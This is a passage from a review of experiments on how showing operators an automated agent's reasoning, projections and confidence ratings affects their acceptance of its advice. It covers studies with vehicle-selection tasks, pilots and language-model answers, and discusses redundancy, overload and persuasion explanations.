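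Tatasciore and colleagues thought the two kinds of information might strengthen each other, because a low rating could prompt students to study the agent's reasoning more closely. Instead, the fuller display raised hits by 6 points without the ratings and by 4 points with them, a borderline difference (*p* = .05). If the difference is real, the ratings and the reasoning partly substituted for each other.

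### How students used the ratings

Students did not ignore the ratings. The table shows how those with the fuller display responded to each label.

| | Somewhat confident (60%) | Highly confident (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 89% | 93% |
| Correct rejection rate | 75% | 67% |
| Accuracy (calculated) | 83% | 90% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.29 | −0.57 |

They were more inclined to accept highly confident advice, whether it was right or wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong almost equally well under both confidence labels. The pattern was similar with the simple display, where the correct rejection rate was 74% for somewhat confident advice and 62% for highly confident advice. Because the two labels were equally common, the extra caution toward somewhat confident advice and the extra acceptance of highly confident advice roughly cancelled out.

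The choice of 60% and 90% helps explain why the ratings didn't improve accuracy. Even somewhat confident advice was more often right than wrong, so a student who relied only on the rating, and who cared equally about both kinds of mistake, should have accepted all the advice. That would give 75% accuracy, the same as accepting all of it without seeing the ratings.

Confidence ratings could still help a student who also checked the plan, by indicating how strong the evidence against it should be before the student rejects it, but the possible gain was small. For a student with a d′ of 2, about the average with the fuller display, the best threshold without ratings gives an accuracy of about 87%. Using the best threshold for each rating raises this to about 89%, but the student would have to accept more than half of the wrong recommendations that came with high confidence.

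The ratings could have made a large difference only by improving how well students checked the advice. Students took longer over somewhat confident advice, about 12.0 seconds compared with 10.3, and reported a higher workload, but they were no better at judging it. Some of the extra time may reflect the different mix of decisions, since the averages include only correct decisions and more of these were rejections when confidence was low.

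The labels didn't help students decide what to check, because Tatasciore and colleagues assigned the labels to missions at random, apart from fixing how many right and wrong recommendations got each label. A real agent would probably be less confident when two plans were close or when conditions on the route were complicated. Its low ratings would then also point to the missions where the operator is most likely to make a mistake, which could make the ratings more useful or harder to act on.

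The confidence ratings could have saved students work even though they didn't improve accuracy. Highly confident advice was right about 90% of the time. Students with the fuller display were also right about 90% of the time on those missions, so they could have done as well by accepting all of the advice without checking it. Students with the simple display were right 86% of the time, so checking made them slightly less accurate than the agent. On missions with somewhat confident advice, checking raised accuracy from 60% to 83% with the fuller display. An operator with other things to do might therefore check only the less confident advice.

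Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that they may have found no benefit because participants had no second task. In some earlier experiments where participants did have a second task, alarms with several levels of urgency helped more than simple on-off alarms. However, operators who accepted all highly confident advice would miss all five mistakes the agent made with high confidence in each set of 100 missions, while students with the fuller display missed only one or two. The extra misses may outweigh any benefit if a mistake could sink a ship.

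Students could also have gained a little accuracy by accepting highly confident advice more readily. This may help explain an odd result cited in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), that presenting an AI as more confident than it really is can make people's final decisions more accurate. If people are too reluctant to follow good advice, an exaggerated rating could offset that, but it would also encourage them to accept the AI's mistakes, and they might stop believing the ratings once they noticed the exaggeration. The 2025 paper takes a less deceptive approach, adjusting a calibrated model's displayed confidence for the way people tend to distort probabilities, and reports better decisions.

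### Pilots who gained from confidence ratings

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, found a clear benefit. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

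The confidence ratings shown to the pilots were far more informative than those shown to the students. Tatasciore and colleagues report that the icing aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high, but only 25% of the time when it was low. A low rating was therefore a good reason to reject the advice, even for a pilot who checked nothing else. Many pilots said they rejected advice when confidence was low, which led them to reject some good advice too.

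We can see how large the difference is by assuming that half of the advice has each rating and that there are only two options.

| Accuracy on high- and low-rated advice | Accepting all advice | Best use of the rating alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 75% | 75% | 0 points |
| 89% and 25% | 57% | 82% | 25 points |

If an agent had only two plans to choose from, it would be strange for it to be usually wrong when its confidence was low, because it could do better by recommending the other plan. This makes more sense with many plans, since the best one available could have only a 25% chance of being right. The operator would then know that the plan was doubtful, but not what to do instead.

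The confidence ratings shown to the pilots also changed over time. Pilots who saw them were more likely to reverse their first response to icing when it didn't work. This wasn't possible in the students' task, where each decision was final. The pilots' experiment compared showing these ratings with giving a general statement of the aid's reliability, so it doesn't show what confidence adds for someone who can already see the aid's reasoning.

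### When people had their own evidence

Confidence ratings should be especially useful when people can form their own judgement and must decide whether to trust it over the agent's. Bartlett and McCarley (*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, 2017) tested this by asking people whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. An automated aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer first. In one experiment, it also gave a number that was higher when its evidence was stronger. When the number was close to zero, the aid was almost guessing, and a person with a clear impression of the image had good reason to overrule it.

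The aid raised d′ by 0.48 with its confidence numbers and by 0.55 without them, with 36 people in each analysis. The 95% interval for the effect of the numbers runs from a loss of 0.41 to a gain of 0.27. Under Bartlett and McCarley's models of ideal performance, perfect use of the numbers would have added about 0.3, so people seem to have got little or none of that benefit. They were right about 90% of the time with the aid and its numbers, and would have done better by accepting all its answers.

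One possible reason is that people didn't know what a rating such as 2.14 meant. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, therefore tried showing the strength of the evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating or a verbal expression of confidence. Performance was similar with all four. This makes it less likely that the students choosing between vehicles would have done much better with percentages than with "highly" and "somewhat" confident, though the tasks are very different.

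*Transparent systems, opaque results* also found no benefit from showing a collision-avoidance aid's confidence estimates alongside its recommendations. People followed the aid less often on difficult problems, where it was less reliable. As in the dot experiments, the display showed the aid's confidence but not its reasons.

### Confidence scores from language models

Scripted agents can be given confidence ratings that are accurate by design, but language models have to estimate their own confidence and often do it badly. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* cites research in which models expressed high confidence in their answers whether or not the answers were right.

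*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) added such scores to answers that already included reasoning. The study gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions each, with answers from gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. They were divided into four groups of 48. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, one saw a single score for the whole answer, one saw a score for each reasoning step, and one saw words highlighted by the model's uncertainty about each one.

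| Uncertainty shown | Accuracy | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.7% | 83% | 52% |
| For the whole answer | 61.7% | 77% | 55% |
| For each reasoning step | 64.6% | 82% | 52% |
| For each word | 64.8% | 89% | 57% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant. If we treat every answer as independent, the 95% interval for the effect of the single score runs from a loss of about 11 points to a gain of about 3. The true interval is probably somewhat wider because each person answered eight questions, but a large gain looks unlikely. This fits the result with unmanned vehicles, although the people, the task and the type of agent all differed.

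The scores may not have been accurate enough to help. The researchers got the single score by asking the model to rate its own answer, and they did not select answers with accurate scores, to keep the display realistic. The experiment therefore tests scores that people might have seen in practice at the time. It doesn't show whether well-calibrated scores from a newer model would improve decisions.

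One of the displays seems to have discouraged checking. People who saw a score for each reasoning step were less likely than those who saw no scores to click on links (32% compared with 56%) or search the web (25% compared with 34%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. But it also rearranged the reasoning into a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, which could have made people feel that they had already seen both sides, whatever the scores were.

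*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) varied the explanation instead of the certainty score, which all 208 participants saw. Participants were shown a language model's verdicts on eight factual claims, could open the evidence behind each verdict, and then chose whether to use it or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and some no explanation.

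| Verdicts used | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64% | 44% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 66% | 50% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 58% | 46% |

Certainty clearly affected whether people used the verdict, while the type of explanation had no significant effect and did not change how people responded to certainty. The students in Tatasciore and colleagues' study also responded to confidence in much the same way with both displays. Seeing more of the reasoning doesn't seem to stop people from relying on the confidence score.

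Relying on the certainty score could not have helped people in this experiment, because Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that wrong verdicts were as likely as right ones to have high certainty. People were still 16 percentage points more likely to use verdicts with high certainty, although they named certainty as a basis for only 31% of their decisions. They used right verdicts more often than wrong ones (73% compared with 36%), probably because they could read the evidence. The experiment had no group without certainty scores, so it can't show whether the scores made decisions worse.

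People may learn to correct for misleading confidence scores if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether a simulated AI was right, using only its stated confidence. The AI was right half of the time, and people found out after each of 50 trials whether their judgment was correct. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with accurate scores. When the researchers reversed the scores, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of people never learned to use the reversed scores well.

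These people had much better conditions for learning than most operators would have. They had no plan to evaluate, the scores were informative enough for an ideal observer to be right 97% of the time, and they found out immediately when they were wrong. An operator who rejects a plan may never learn whether it would have worked, which makes it hard to discover that plans the agent is 90% confident in work only 70% of the time.

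## Why more information might not help

In 2017, Bhaskara called for research into why the most transparent display was not always the best one. The three most common explanations are that the extra information may repeat what operators can already work out, use up attention they need for checking, or make advice more convincing whether or not it is right.

### When the reasoning is already enough

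The premise of the redundancy argument is that a decision depends on a limited set of facts, such as which vehicle will arrive first and what the commander cares about. If operators learn those facts from the agent's reasoning, either directly or by inference, then another display based on the same facts can't change what they decide.

Real operators often don't work out everything they could from the information they have. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two unmanned vehicles on each of 120 missions, with advice from a scripted agent. Everyone saw which vehicle the agent rated better on time, fuel and discoverability, along with the agent's final scores. Half also saw how the agent calculated each score, including which route conditions it used and how much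 it added or subtracted for each.

This breakdown was nearly redundant, because the map already showed each vehicle's starting scores and the effect of every condition. If the map gave a travel time of 20 minutes plus 14 for a storm, but the agent's final score was 30, an operator could tell that the agent had made a mistake. Yet the breakdown raised the hit rate from 88% to 94%. People who saw it also decided faster and reported less workload. Their correct rejection rate did not change.

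Gegoff and colleagues counted a hit only when someone both accepted a correct recommendation and correctly judged whether the agent's information was accurate. Part of the gain may therefore come from better detection of faulty figures rather than better choices of vehicle. Either way, people without the breakdown could have gotten more from the screen.

The argument also fails when the addition contains new facts, such as the projected scores for both plans in the IMPACT experiment. But an addition that isn't redundant can still be useless if it leaves out the same facts as the agent's reasoning.

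Redundant information can explain why operators' decisions stop improving, but not why they get worse. Repeating what operators already know should do no harm unless it also distracts or misleads them.

### When there is too much to read

According to the overload argument, extra information can also make decisions worse. Reading another item takes time and attention, so operators with little to spare will check other things less carefully, and that lost checking may matter more than the new item.

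The evidence on decision time is mixed. Stowers and colleagues found that people decided more slowly with the full IMPACT display, but several other experiments found the opposite. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* pools up to six experiments on choosing between unmanned vehicles. People made correct decisions faster and reported less workload with the fullest display than with the simplest. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues also found that transparency sped people up, with a medium-sized effect.

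Giving operators more information can reduce their effort because they don't have to work out what the agent is doing if they can see it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* weighs this saving against the effort of processing a fuller display, and suggests that which is larger may depend on the display's design.

People's choices give some idea of how they see this balance. In the two new experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, participants could call up the fuller display without losing time or adding clutter, but they did so on only about 41% of missions, and 33 of the 161 participants never used it. The researchers suggest that people were avoiding the effort of reading it. However, in the experiment where people rated each mission's difficulty beforehand, they chose the fuller display more often for missions they had rated harder.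 If it had mainly been a burden, we would expect them to avoid it when the task was already demanding.

Some people seem to have trouble using the extra information. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), more transparency helped people with high attention control, the ability to stay focused on what matters and ignore distractions, use the agent's advice more accurately. It did not help people with low attention control. This supports the idea that capacity is limited, although the lack of a benefit doesn't mean the extra information did harm. The experiment also compared the extra displays with no transparency at all, so some people may have had trouble with the reasoning itself rather than the information added to it.

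### A game with talking drones

In *Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency*, Bond, Glenister and colleagues (2021) found increased workload but no improvement in performance. They built a fishing game to imitate the work of the tactical coordinator on a US Navy patrol aircraft, who must follow a stream of spoken reports. Players directed two drones by voice while listening to three others describe the fish nearby.

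The researchers divided 45 people into groups that heard different amounts of detail. When a drone couldn't drop its line, the first group heard only that there was an error. The second group heard that the error concerned deployment, and the third also heard the cause, such as running out of a certain kind of bait.

Players who heard the most detail reported significantly more workload than those who heard the least (*p* = .014), especially mental demand and time pressure. The groups did not differ significantly in fishing accuracy or situation awareness. Bond and colleagues suggest that the long reports kept players listening and waiting for a chance to give a command.

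This is decent evidence that information can be tiring, but not that it makes decisions worse. With 14 to 16 people per group, the experiment was unlikely to detect a difference in performance smaller than about one standard deviation. The game may also have been too hard, since players rarely caught all the fish they needed.

Some results even favour the fullest reports. Players who heard them caught no wrong fish, used less fishing equipment than the group with the least detail, and used fewer nets and flashbangs than the middle group. But the tests of equipment use seem to compare averages for the five rounds instead of results for individual players, so they probably overstate how certain the differences are.

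The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of adding information to reasoning, because the cause of an error is itself a kind of reasoning and only the third group heard it. Speech may also make extra information unusually burdensome, because an operator has to wait for a voice to finish but can skip a line of text.

### Whether questionnaires would show the cost

The players rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a six-scale questionnaire used in many transparency experiments. People usually fill it in after a whole block of missions, so a few difficult decisions may hardly affect the result.

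A more serious problem is that people can keep their workload steady by checking less. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* that people can do this deliberately. In their experiment with unmanned vehicles, participants given more transparency verified the agent's advice less often and decided faster, but their accuracy did not improve and their workload ratings did not change.

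Ratings can therefore stay the same even when people check less. Less checking would be harmful if people stopped looking up figures they still needed, but a good display may let them judge a plan without looking up the figures behind it.

Questionnaires can detect at least some increases in workload, as the fishing game shows. In the first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, people also reported a higher workload when they had to choose a display for each mission. But the many null results can't rule out small increases, or extra demands that people avoid by doing less.

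Physical measures might help detect changes in workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* cites an earlier review in which one study's measurements of pupil diameter suggested a possible increase in workload. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, so a busier screen could change their size without adding mental effort. However, the objective measures in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* showed no increase in workload.

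Giving people a second task is a more direct test, because researchers can measure whether they do worse on it when the display takes up their attention. In the second convoy experiment, which used this method, operators with the longest explanations spotted fewer targets on their camera feeds. This is probably better evidence of a drawback than any of the ratings, although it concerns the second task and not the route decision.

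### A formula for the trade-off

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, offer a way to describe the trade-off mathematically. The information bottleneck is a method for simplifying data while keeping the part that is useful for a particular purpose. Let *X* be the full set of facts, *Y* what the person needs to know and *Z* the simplified version on the display. The method looks for the *Z* with the highest value of

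I(Y;Z) − β·I(X;Z)

The first term is how much the display reveals, in bits, about what the operator needs to know. The second is the display's complexity, or how much it reveals about the full set of facts. The number β sets how heavily complexity is penalized, so a designer would choose a higher β for a busier operator.

Suppose a boat is equally likely to be on any of eight routes, each needing a different amount of fuel, and that it has enough fuel for four of them. A display of the exact amount needed carries 3 bits, since 2³ = 8. A display that shows only whether the boat has enough fuel carries 1 bit. With β = 0.2, the scores are as follows.

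| What the operator needs to know | Display shows whether there is enough fuel | Display shows the exact cost |
|---|---|---|
| Whether there is enough fuel | 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 |
| The exact cost | 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8 | 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 2.4 |

The exact cost is worth showing only to an operator who needs it. For anyone else, the two extra bits are redundant, and they lower the score because they take effort to read. If β were zero, the bits would still be redundant but would not cause overload, so the score would not change.

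Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities match people's experience by giving participants simplified maps of a five-by-five grid in which each square had a value. The maps merged the squares into between one and eight regions. Some grouped squares of similar value, while others grouped them in ways, such as vertical strips, that could be equally complex but less useful for predicting the values. This let the researchers vary complexity and usefulness separately, which cumulative transparency experiments don't do.

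They measured usefulness by its opposite, distortion, which is the average squared error in predicting a square's value from the map. The table gives the correlations for the 45 people in the analysis.

| | Values scattered at random | Values changing gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and knowing which features mattered most | −0.83 | −0.97 |
| Distortion and choosing a good path | −0.68 | −0.63 |
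| Complexity and workload | 0.53 | 0.23 (not significant) |

A combined analysis of both grids found a significant link between complexity and workload. A second experiment, in which the values belonged to colours instead of locations, also found this link. But distortion no longer predicted how well people chose a path there, perhaps because the maps were harder to read. The formula counts bits, so it gives the same result for a clear map and a confusing one with the same content.

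These experiments also did not ask anyone to accept or reject a recommendation. The formula is useful for thinking about how much detail to show, but it doesn't account for the possibility that detail makes bad advice more convincing.

### When a fuller display is more persuasive

According to the agreement argument, advice looks more carefully thought out when it comes with graphs and forecasts. If the agent's wrong advice comes with them too, it also looks better. Operators then accept more advice, both right and wrong, and may stop checking it.

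The best evidence that more information might not help comes from Bhaskara, Duong and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of automation transparency in the management of multiple unmanned vehicles*. Participants tried to choose the best vehicle for each mission with help from an automated recommender that was sometimes wrong. Each person worked with one of three levels of transparency. Showing the reasoning behind the recommendations helped people use the advice more accurately, without taking longer or reporting more workload. Also showing projected outcomes as graphics made decisions faster but less accurate, and biased people towards the recommender's advice.

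Later papers describe this experiment differently. Tatasciore and colleagues cite it in their 2024 paper as a case where transparency led to more automation bias, fewer correct rejections and poorer sensitivity. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* appears to count it as a simple gain in accuracy. Both descriptions could arise from Bhaskara and colleagues' own account, in which showing the reasoning helped and showing the projected outcomes did harm.

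The drop in sensitivity suggests that persuasion was not the only problem, since greater willingness to accept advice would not cause that drop. People may have looked at the projected outcome instead of checking the recommendation, which would also explain why they decided faster. Overload is a less likely explanation, because people with too much to read would normally take longer.

Gegoff and colleagues also added information to a display with reasoning, but found a gain. This may be because their fuller display broke the agent's scores down into steps, which makes the calculation easier to check, whereas a picture of the final outcome lets people skip it. Their participants also had to state whether the agent's information was accurate, which probably encouraged them to look at it. Neither explanation is certain, since no experiment has compared the two kinds of display directly.

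### Better judgement and more agreement together

Tatasciore and colleagues found in a 2023 experiment, which they summarise in their 2024 paper, that more transparency helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice but also made them more inclined to accept advice. People improved mostly at accepting correct advice (hits) and much less at rejecting incorrect advice (correct rejections).

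An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose people start with a hit rate of 85% and a correct rejection rate of 72%.

| | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.62 | −0.23 | 85% | 72% |
| Better judgement only | 2.00 | −0.23 | 89% | 78% |
| More leaning towards accepting only | 1.62 | −0.40 | 89% | 66% |
| Both | 2.00 | −0.40 | 92% | 73% |

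Better judgement alone would have raised correct rejections by 6 points, but the extra willingness to accept cancels most of that gain.

The pooled analysis in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* found that, across the research group's experiments, hits and sensitivity rose, correct rejections did not, and people became more inclined to accept the agent's advice. These comparisons did not include the display with reasoning alone, so they don't show which information caused the shift. In the 2021 experiment, the projected outcomes seem to have caused it.

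Leaning towards accepting can make sense. In the first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, the agent was right 80% of the time, and the fuller display moved people's average bias from −0.30 to −0.48. With a d′ of about 1.8, which is roughly what the group averages imply, a bias of about −0.77 would maximise the number of correct decisions. People were still more cautious than was best for accuracy, though the caution may be worthwhile if accepting a bad plan is the worse mistake.

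Giving people a recommendation at all may be part of the problem. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this with 142 students, who each completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no extra information from the system, another saw its calculated scores, and a third also saw how it had calculated them.

When given recommendations, students chose the right vehicle more often and decided faster, but they were worse at recognising when the system's information was inaccurate. Gegoff and colleagues infer from this that people examined the information more closely without a recommendation. This supports the claim that recommendations reduce checking, but it doesn't show that adding information to them reduces checking further.

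The additional information significantly improved students' choice of vehicle only when they also had a recommendation. Without one, closer examination of the information did not lead to better decisions, perhaps because students had to combine all the figures themselves.

### What each argument predicts

The three arguments make different predictions about what happens when a display that already includes reasoning gets an addition.

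| Argument | Hits | Correct rejections | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | No change | No change | Slightly longer for reading, or shorter if the addition saves a calculation |
| Overload | Fall, unless people start accepting advice by default | Fall | Longer, unless people give up checking |
| Agreement | Rise | Fall | Shorter |

In Bhaskara and colleagues' study, participants made faster, less accurate decisions and were biased towards the advice, which fits the agreement argument best. So does the reversal in the first RoboLeader experiment, where people accepted more wrong advice after the display added the time of the report. The 2023 result from Gegoff and colleagues doesn't fit any of the three arguments, because hits rose without a fall in correct rejections. The added information seems to have improved people's decisions, though it may also have made them agree with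 the advice somewhat more often.

Overload and agreement are hard to separate when people are short of time. Someone with too much to read may give up and accept the advice, which looks the same in the data as being persuaded by it. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by repeating the 2021 comparison with and without a time limit. If projected outcomes lowered correct rejections only under the limit, overload would be the more likely cause. If the drop were just as large without a limit, the agreement argument would be much stronger.

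## How the task, the display and the operator change the result

Most experiments that vary the stakes, the time limit or the type of operator compare a display with little transparency to one that adds both the agent's reasoning and its projections. They can show when transparency helps, but they give only indirect evidence about what else to show once operators can see the reasoning. For example, if a tight time limit eliminated the benefit of adding both, we couldn't tell whether operators had stopped using the reasoning, the projections or both.

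Several of these experiments use a task that Loft, Tatasciore, Gegoff and their colleagues have studied, in which operators choose between two unmanned vehicles. The displays in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* resemble those in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment on confidence ratings. The low-transparency display shows how heavily the agent weights each factor. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the agent rates better on each factor and how it calculated the scores. The researchers treat this fuller display as covering all three SAT levels, because the calculation projects how conditions along the route will affect each vehicle. The display includes no information about uncertainty or confidence.

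### When mistakes cost more

Loft and colleagues tested whether people treat an agent's advice differently when more is at stake. Participants chose vehicles with help from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. A wrong choice reduced their bonus, and by more on high-risk missions. Each participant used the aid at one of two levels of transparency and could pay to check its advice with a calculator.

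On high-risk missions, people checked the advice more often, rejected more of it when it was wrong, and reported a higher workload. More transparency reduced checking but did not make decisions more accurate or help people catch more bad advice.

People normally took longer over high-risk decisions, but not when they had the more transparent display. This saved time without making their decisions worse if they still rejected as much bad advice on those missions. If they rejected less, they had given up some of the extra care that high-risk decisions need.

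The first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* used the same kind of incentive with 73 students and found no effect of risk on accuracy or decision time. The researchers doubt that the students ignored the stakes, since the incentive had worked before. One difference is that the students had no calculator. They may have wanted to be more careful on high-risk missions, but their only obvious option was to look at the same screen for longer, and they had at most 24 seconds to decide.

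### When the agent is less reliable

The 2023 experiment by Gegoff and colleagues is more relevant to showing operators more than reasoning, because the fuller display only broke down scores that everyone could see. The researchers also varied the agent's reliability, making it reliable on 65% of missions for about half of the 193 participants and on 90% for the rest. They counted a mission as unreliable if the agent's information contained an error, even when it recommended the right vehicle. Participants didn't know the exact figures, but the researchers told one group that the agent was "only reasonably reliable" and the other that it was highly reliable.

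The breakdown raised hits from 88% to 94% overall, and almost all of that gain came from people who had the less reliable agent. The figures below are estimates based on the published averages and test results.

| Hit rate | Less reliable agent | More reliable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 83% | 93% |
| Final scores and breakdown | 93% | 94% |

The gain on the right may be small partly because people with the more reliable agent already did well without the breakdown, which left little room to improve. The two groups also faced different missions, which could explain the difference between them. The less reliable agent more often gave faulty information, and a hit required people to notice the fault as well as choose the right vehicle. But Gegoff and colleagues repeated the analysis on 90 missions that were identical for both groups and found the same effects or stronger ones.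 On those missions, the groups differed in what they had come to expect of the agent.

Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protected people against disuse, which means rejecting good advice from an agent with a poor record. This is plausible, but a hit also required people to judge the agent's figures correctly, so part of the 10-point gap may come from people wrongly doubting the figures rather than refusing good plans.

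The breakdown did not help people catch bad advice from the reliable agent. Those who saw it rejected 65% of that agent's wrong recommendations, compared with 67% for those who saw only the final scores. People who saw the breakdown rejected 76% of the less reliable agent's wrong recommendations. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people looked at the breakdown less carefully when the agent had a good record.

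The evidence for this is weaker than for the effect on hits. The published *p* value for the drop from 76% to 65% is .02, but this appears to be one-sided, and the usual two-sided value would be about .04. Reliability did not matter significantly more with the breakdown than without it (*p* = .12). The reliable agent gave faulty information on only 12 of 120 missions, and its recommendation was still right on some of those, so each person's correct rejection rate is based on a small number of decisions.

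These results make it hard to say which operators need the extra detail most. It helps them catch mistakes most when the agent makes mistakes often. But operators with a very reliable agent are the most likely to stop checking, and the breakdown made no difference to how well they caught mistakes.

### When there is less time, or the evidence keeps changing

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (Tatasciore and Loft, 2024), people had either 25 or 12 seconds for each choice between vehicles. With less time, they used the automation's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Higher transparency improved accuracy, trust and usability ratings, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

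Transparency could still have helped under time pressure. Suppose accuracy fell from 80% to 74% with the simpler display and from 86% to 80% with the fuller one. The loss would have been the same with both displays, but people would have been six points more accurate with the fuller one at either speed.

If too much information were the main problem with fuller displays, their advantage should shrink or disappear at 12 seconds. Tatasciore and Loft do think time pressure can affect how people process transparent information, but their experiment doesn't show which part of that information people would give up first. Chen and colleagues suggested in 2014 that a hurried operator might do well enough with the plan and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. Testing this would require a display that leaves the reasoning out.

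A demanding task can use up attention, just as time pressure can. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people made a series of moves and kept track of the evidence to work out which ship was hostile and how it was behaving, with help from an automated aid. Response times suggested that people read the aid's reasons, but the reasons did not improve their accuracy.

The paper offers two possible reasons. Once people had picked out the right ship, they also identified its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, so the explanation may have been redundant with what they could already see. Alternatively, remembering past moves may have overloaded their working memory, leaving too little to use the explanation. The accuracy results fit both reasons.

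### Letting people choose how much to see

If the value of more information depends on the mission, people might do better by asking for it only when they need it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* calls this "adaptable" transparency and proposes that people who ask for information are also more likely to read it properly. Two experiments compared a display that people could expand with displays fixed at low or high transparency. The scripted agent was right 80% of the time in both experiments.

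In the first experiment, each of the 73 students completed 100 missions with assigned displays, half low-transparency and half high-transparency in mixed order, and 50 missions on which they chose the display. Before each decision, they looked at the mission for six seconds without seeing the vehicles' scores or the agent's advice. They then rated how difficult the mission looked and chose low or high transparency before the advice appeared.

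Students chose high transparency on 39% of these missions. Twelve never chose it, four always did and 57 chose it on some missions. On average, they rated missions at 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty when they chose it and at 3.9 when they didn't. They chose it on 40% of high-risk missions and 37% of low-risk ones. The 95% confidence interval for that difference, calculated from the published test, runs from about 1 percentage point lower on high-risk missions to 7 points higher, so risk had little influence on the choice, if any.

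| First experiment | Fixed low | Fixed high | Own choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missions with the fuller display | 0% | 100% | 39% |
| Hit rate | 88% | 92% | 91% |
| Response bias (c) | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

Letting operators choose the display did not improve any measure over the fixed high display. Sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the three conditions, and neither did correct rejections, which were highest with the fixed low display. The higher hit rates therefore seem to come mostly from operators being more willing to accept advice.

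When students could choose their display, they got about three-quarters of the fixed high display's gain in hits while looking at the fuller display on well under half of the missions. This could mean that they opened it where it was most useful, which would favour letting operators choose. But the fixed high display's gain was only four points, and the difference could easily be noise. Students also reported a higher workload for the block in which they had to choose.

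This experiment's design also limited how much choosing could help. Students had to decide whether to ask for more information before they saw the recommendation, so they could not ask in response to advice that looked odd. At that point they could judge whether a mission was complicated, but not whether the agent had made a mistake on it.

The second experiment removed this restriction. In it, 88 new students did a block of 50 missions with each type of display. In the block with a choice, every mission started with low transparency, and students could click to see the rest of the information at any time within the 30-second limit. There was no preview, difficulty rating or information about risk.

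Students asked for the fuller display on 43% of missions, barely more often than before. Twenty-one students never asked for it, and 12 always did. Of those who asked at least once, 63% later said they had decided based on how difficult the mission seemed, for example when several conditions affected the routes.

Students had more hits with the fixed high display, and when they could choose their display, than with the fixed low display. Hits were about 0.2 standard deviations higher with the fixed high display than with the choice, but the difference just missed significance (*p* = .053). The interval runs from no difference to an advantage of about 0.4 for the fixed display. Correct rejections did not differ. Students decided faster with the fixed high display than with the fixed low one, but not significantly faster when they could choose. Apart from more hits, the only clear benefit of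 the choice over the fixed low display was higher trust in the agent.

Letting students choose when to see the fuller display may not help because people are bad at knowing when they need more information. The researchers raise this possibility but are reluctant to conclude that students asked too rarely. They can't settle it by comparing missions where students asked with those where they didn't, because students asked more often on harder missions, where they would have made more mistakes anyway. A fairer test would sometimes override students' choices at random. Students would be choosing well if those who asked for the fuller display did much worse without it and those who hadn't asked did no better with it.

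*Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes an earlier study with a somewhat better result. People who requested information as they needed it decided faster and trusted the system more than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order. Their accuracy was similar, and they asked for high transparency on 68% of trials. However, stepping through every item is slower than seeing everything at once, so part of the advantage may come from how inconvenient the fixed sequence was.

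In both of the 2025 experiments, students could choose only between little information and the full package. Researchers would learn more about the effect of adding to the reasoning from a display that always showed the reasoning and let operators open the forecast, the uncertainty or the confidence rating separately. They could see which items operators want and when, though the results so far give no reason to assume that the information operators ask for improves their decisions.

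### Three experiments in a nuclear control room

Student participants have only about an hour of training in the task. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested licensed operating crews in a simulator of a whole nuclear power plant.

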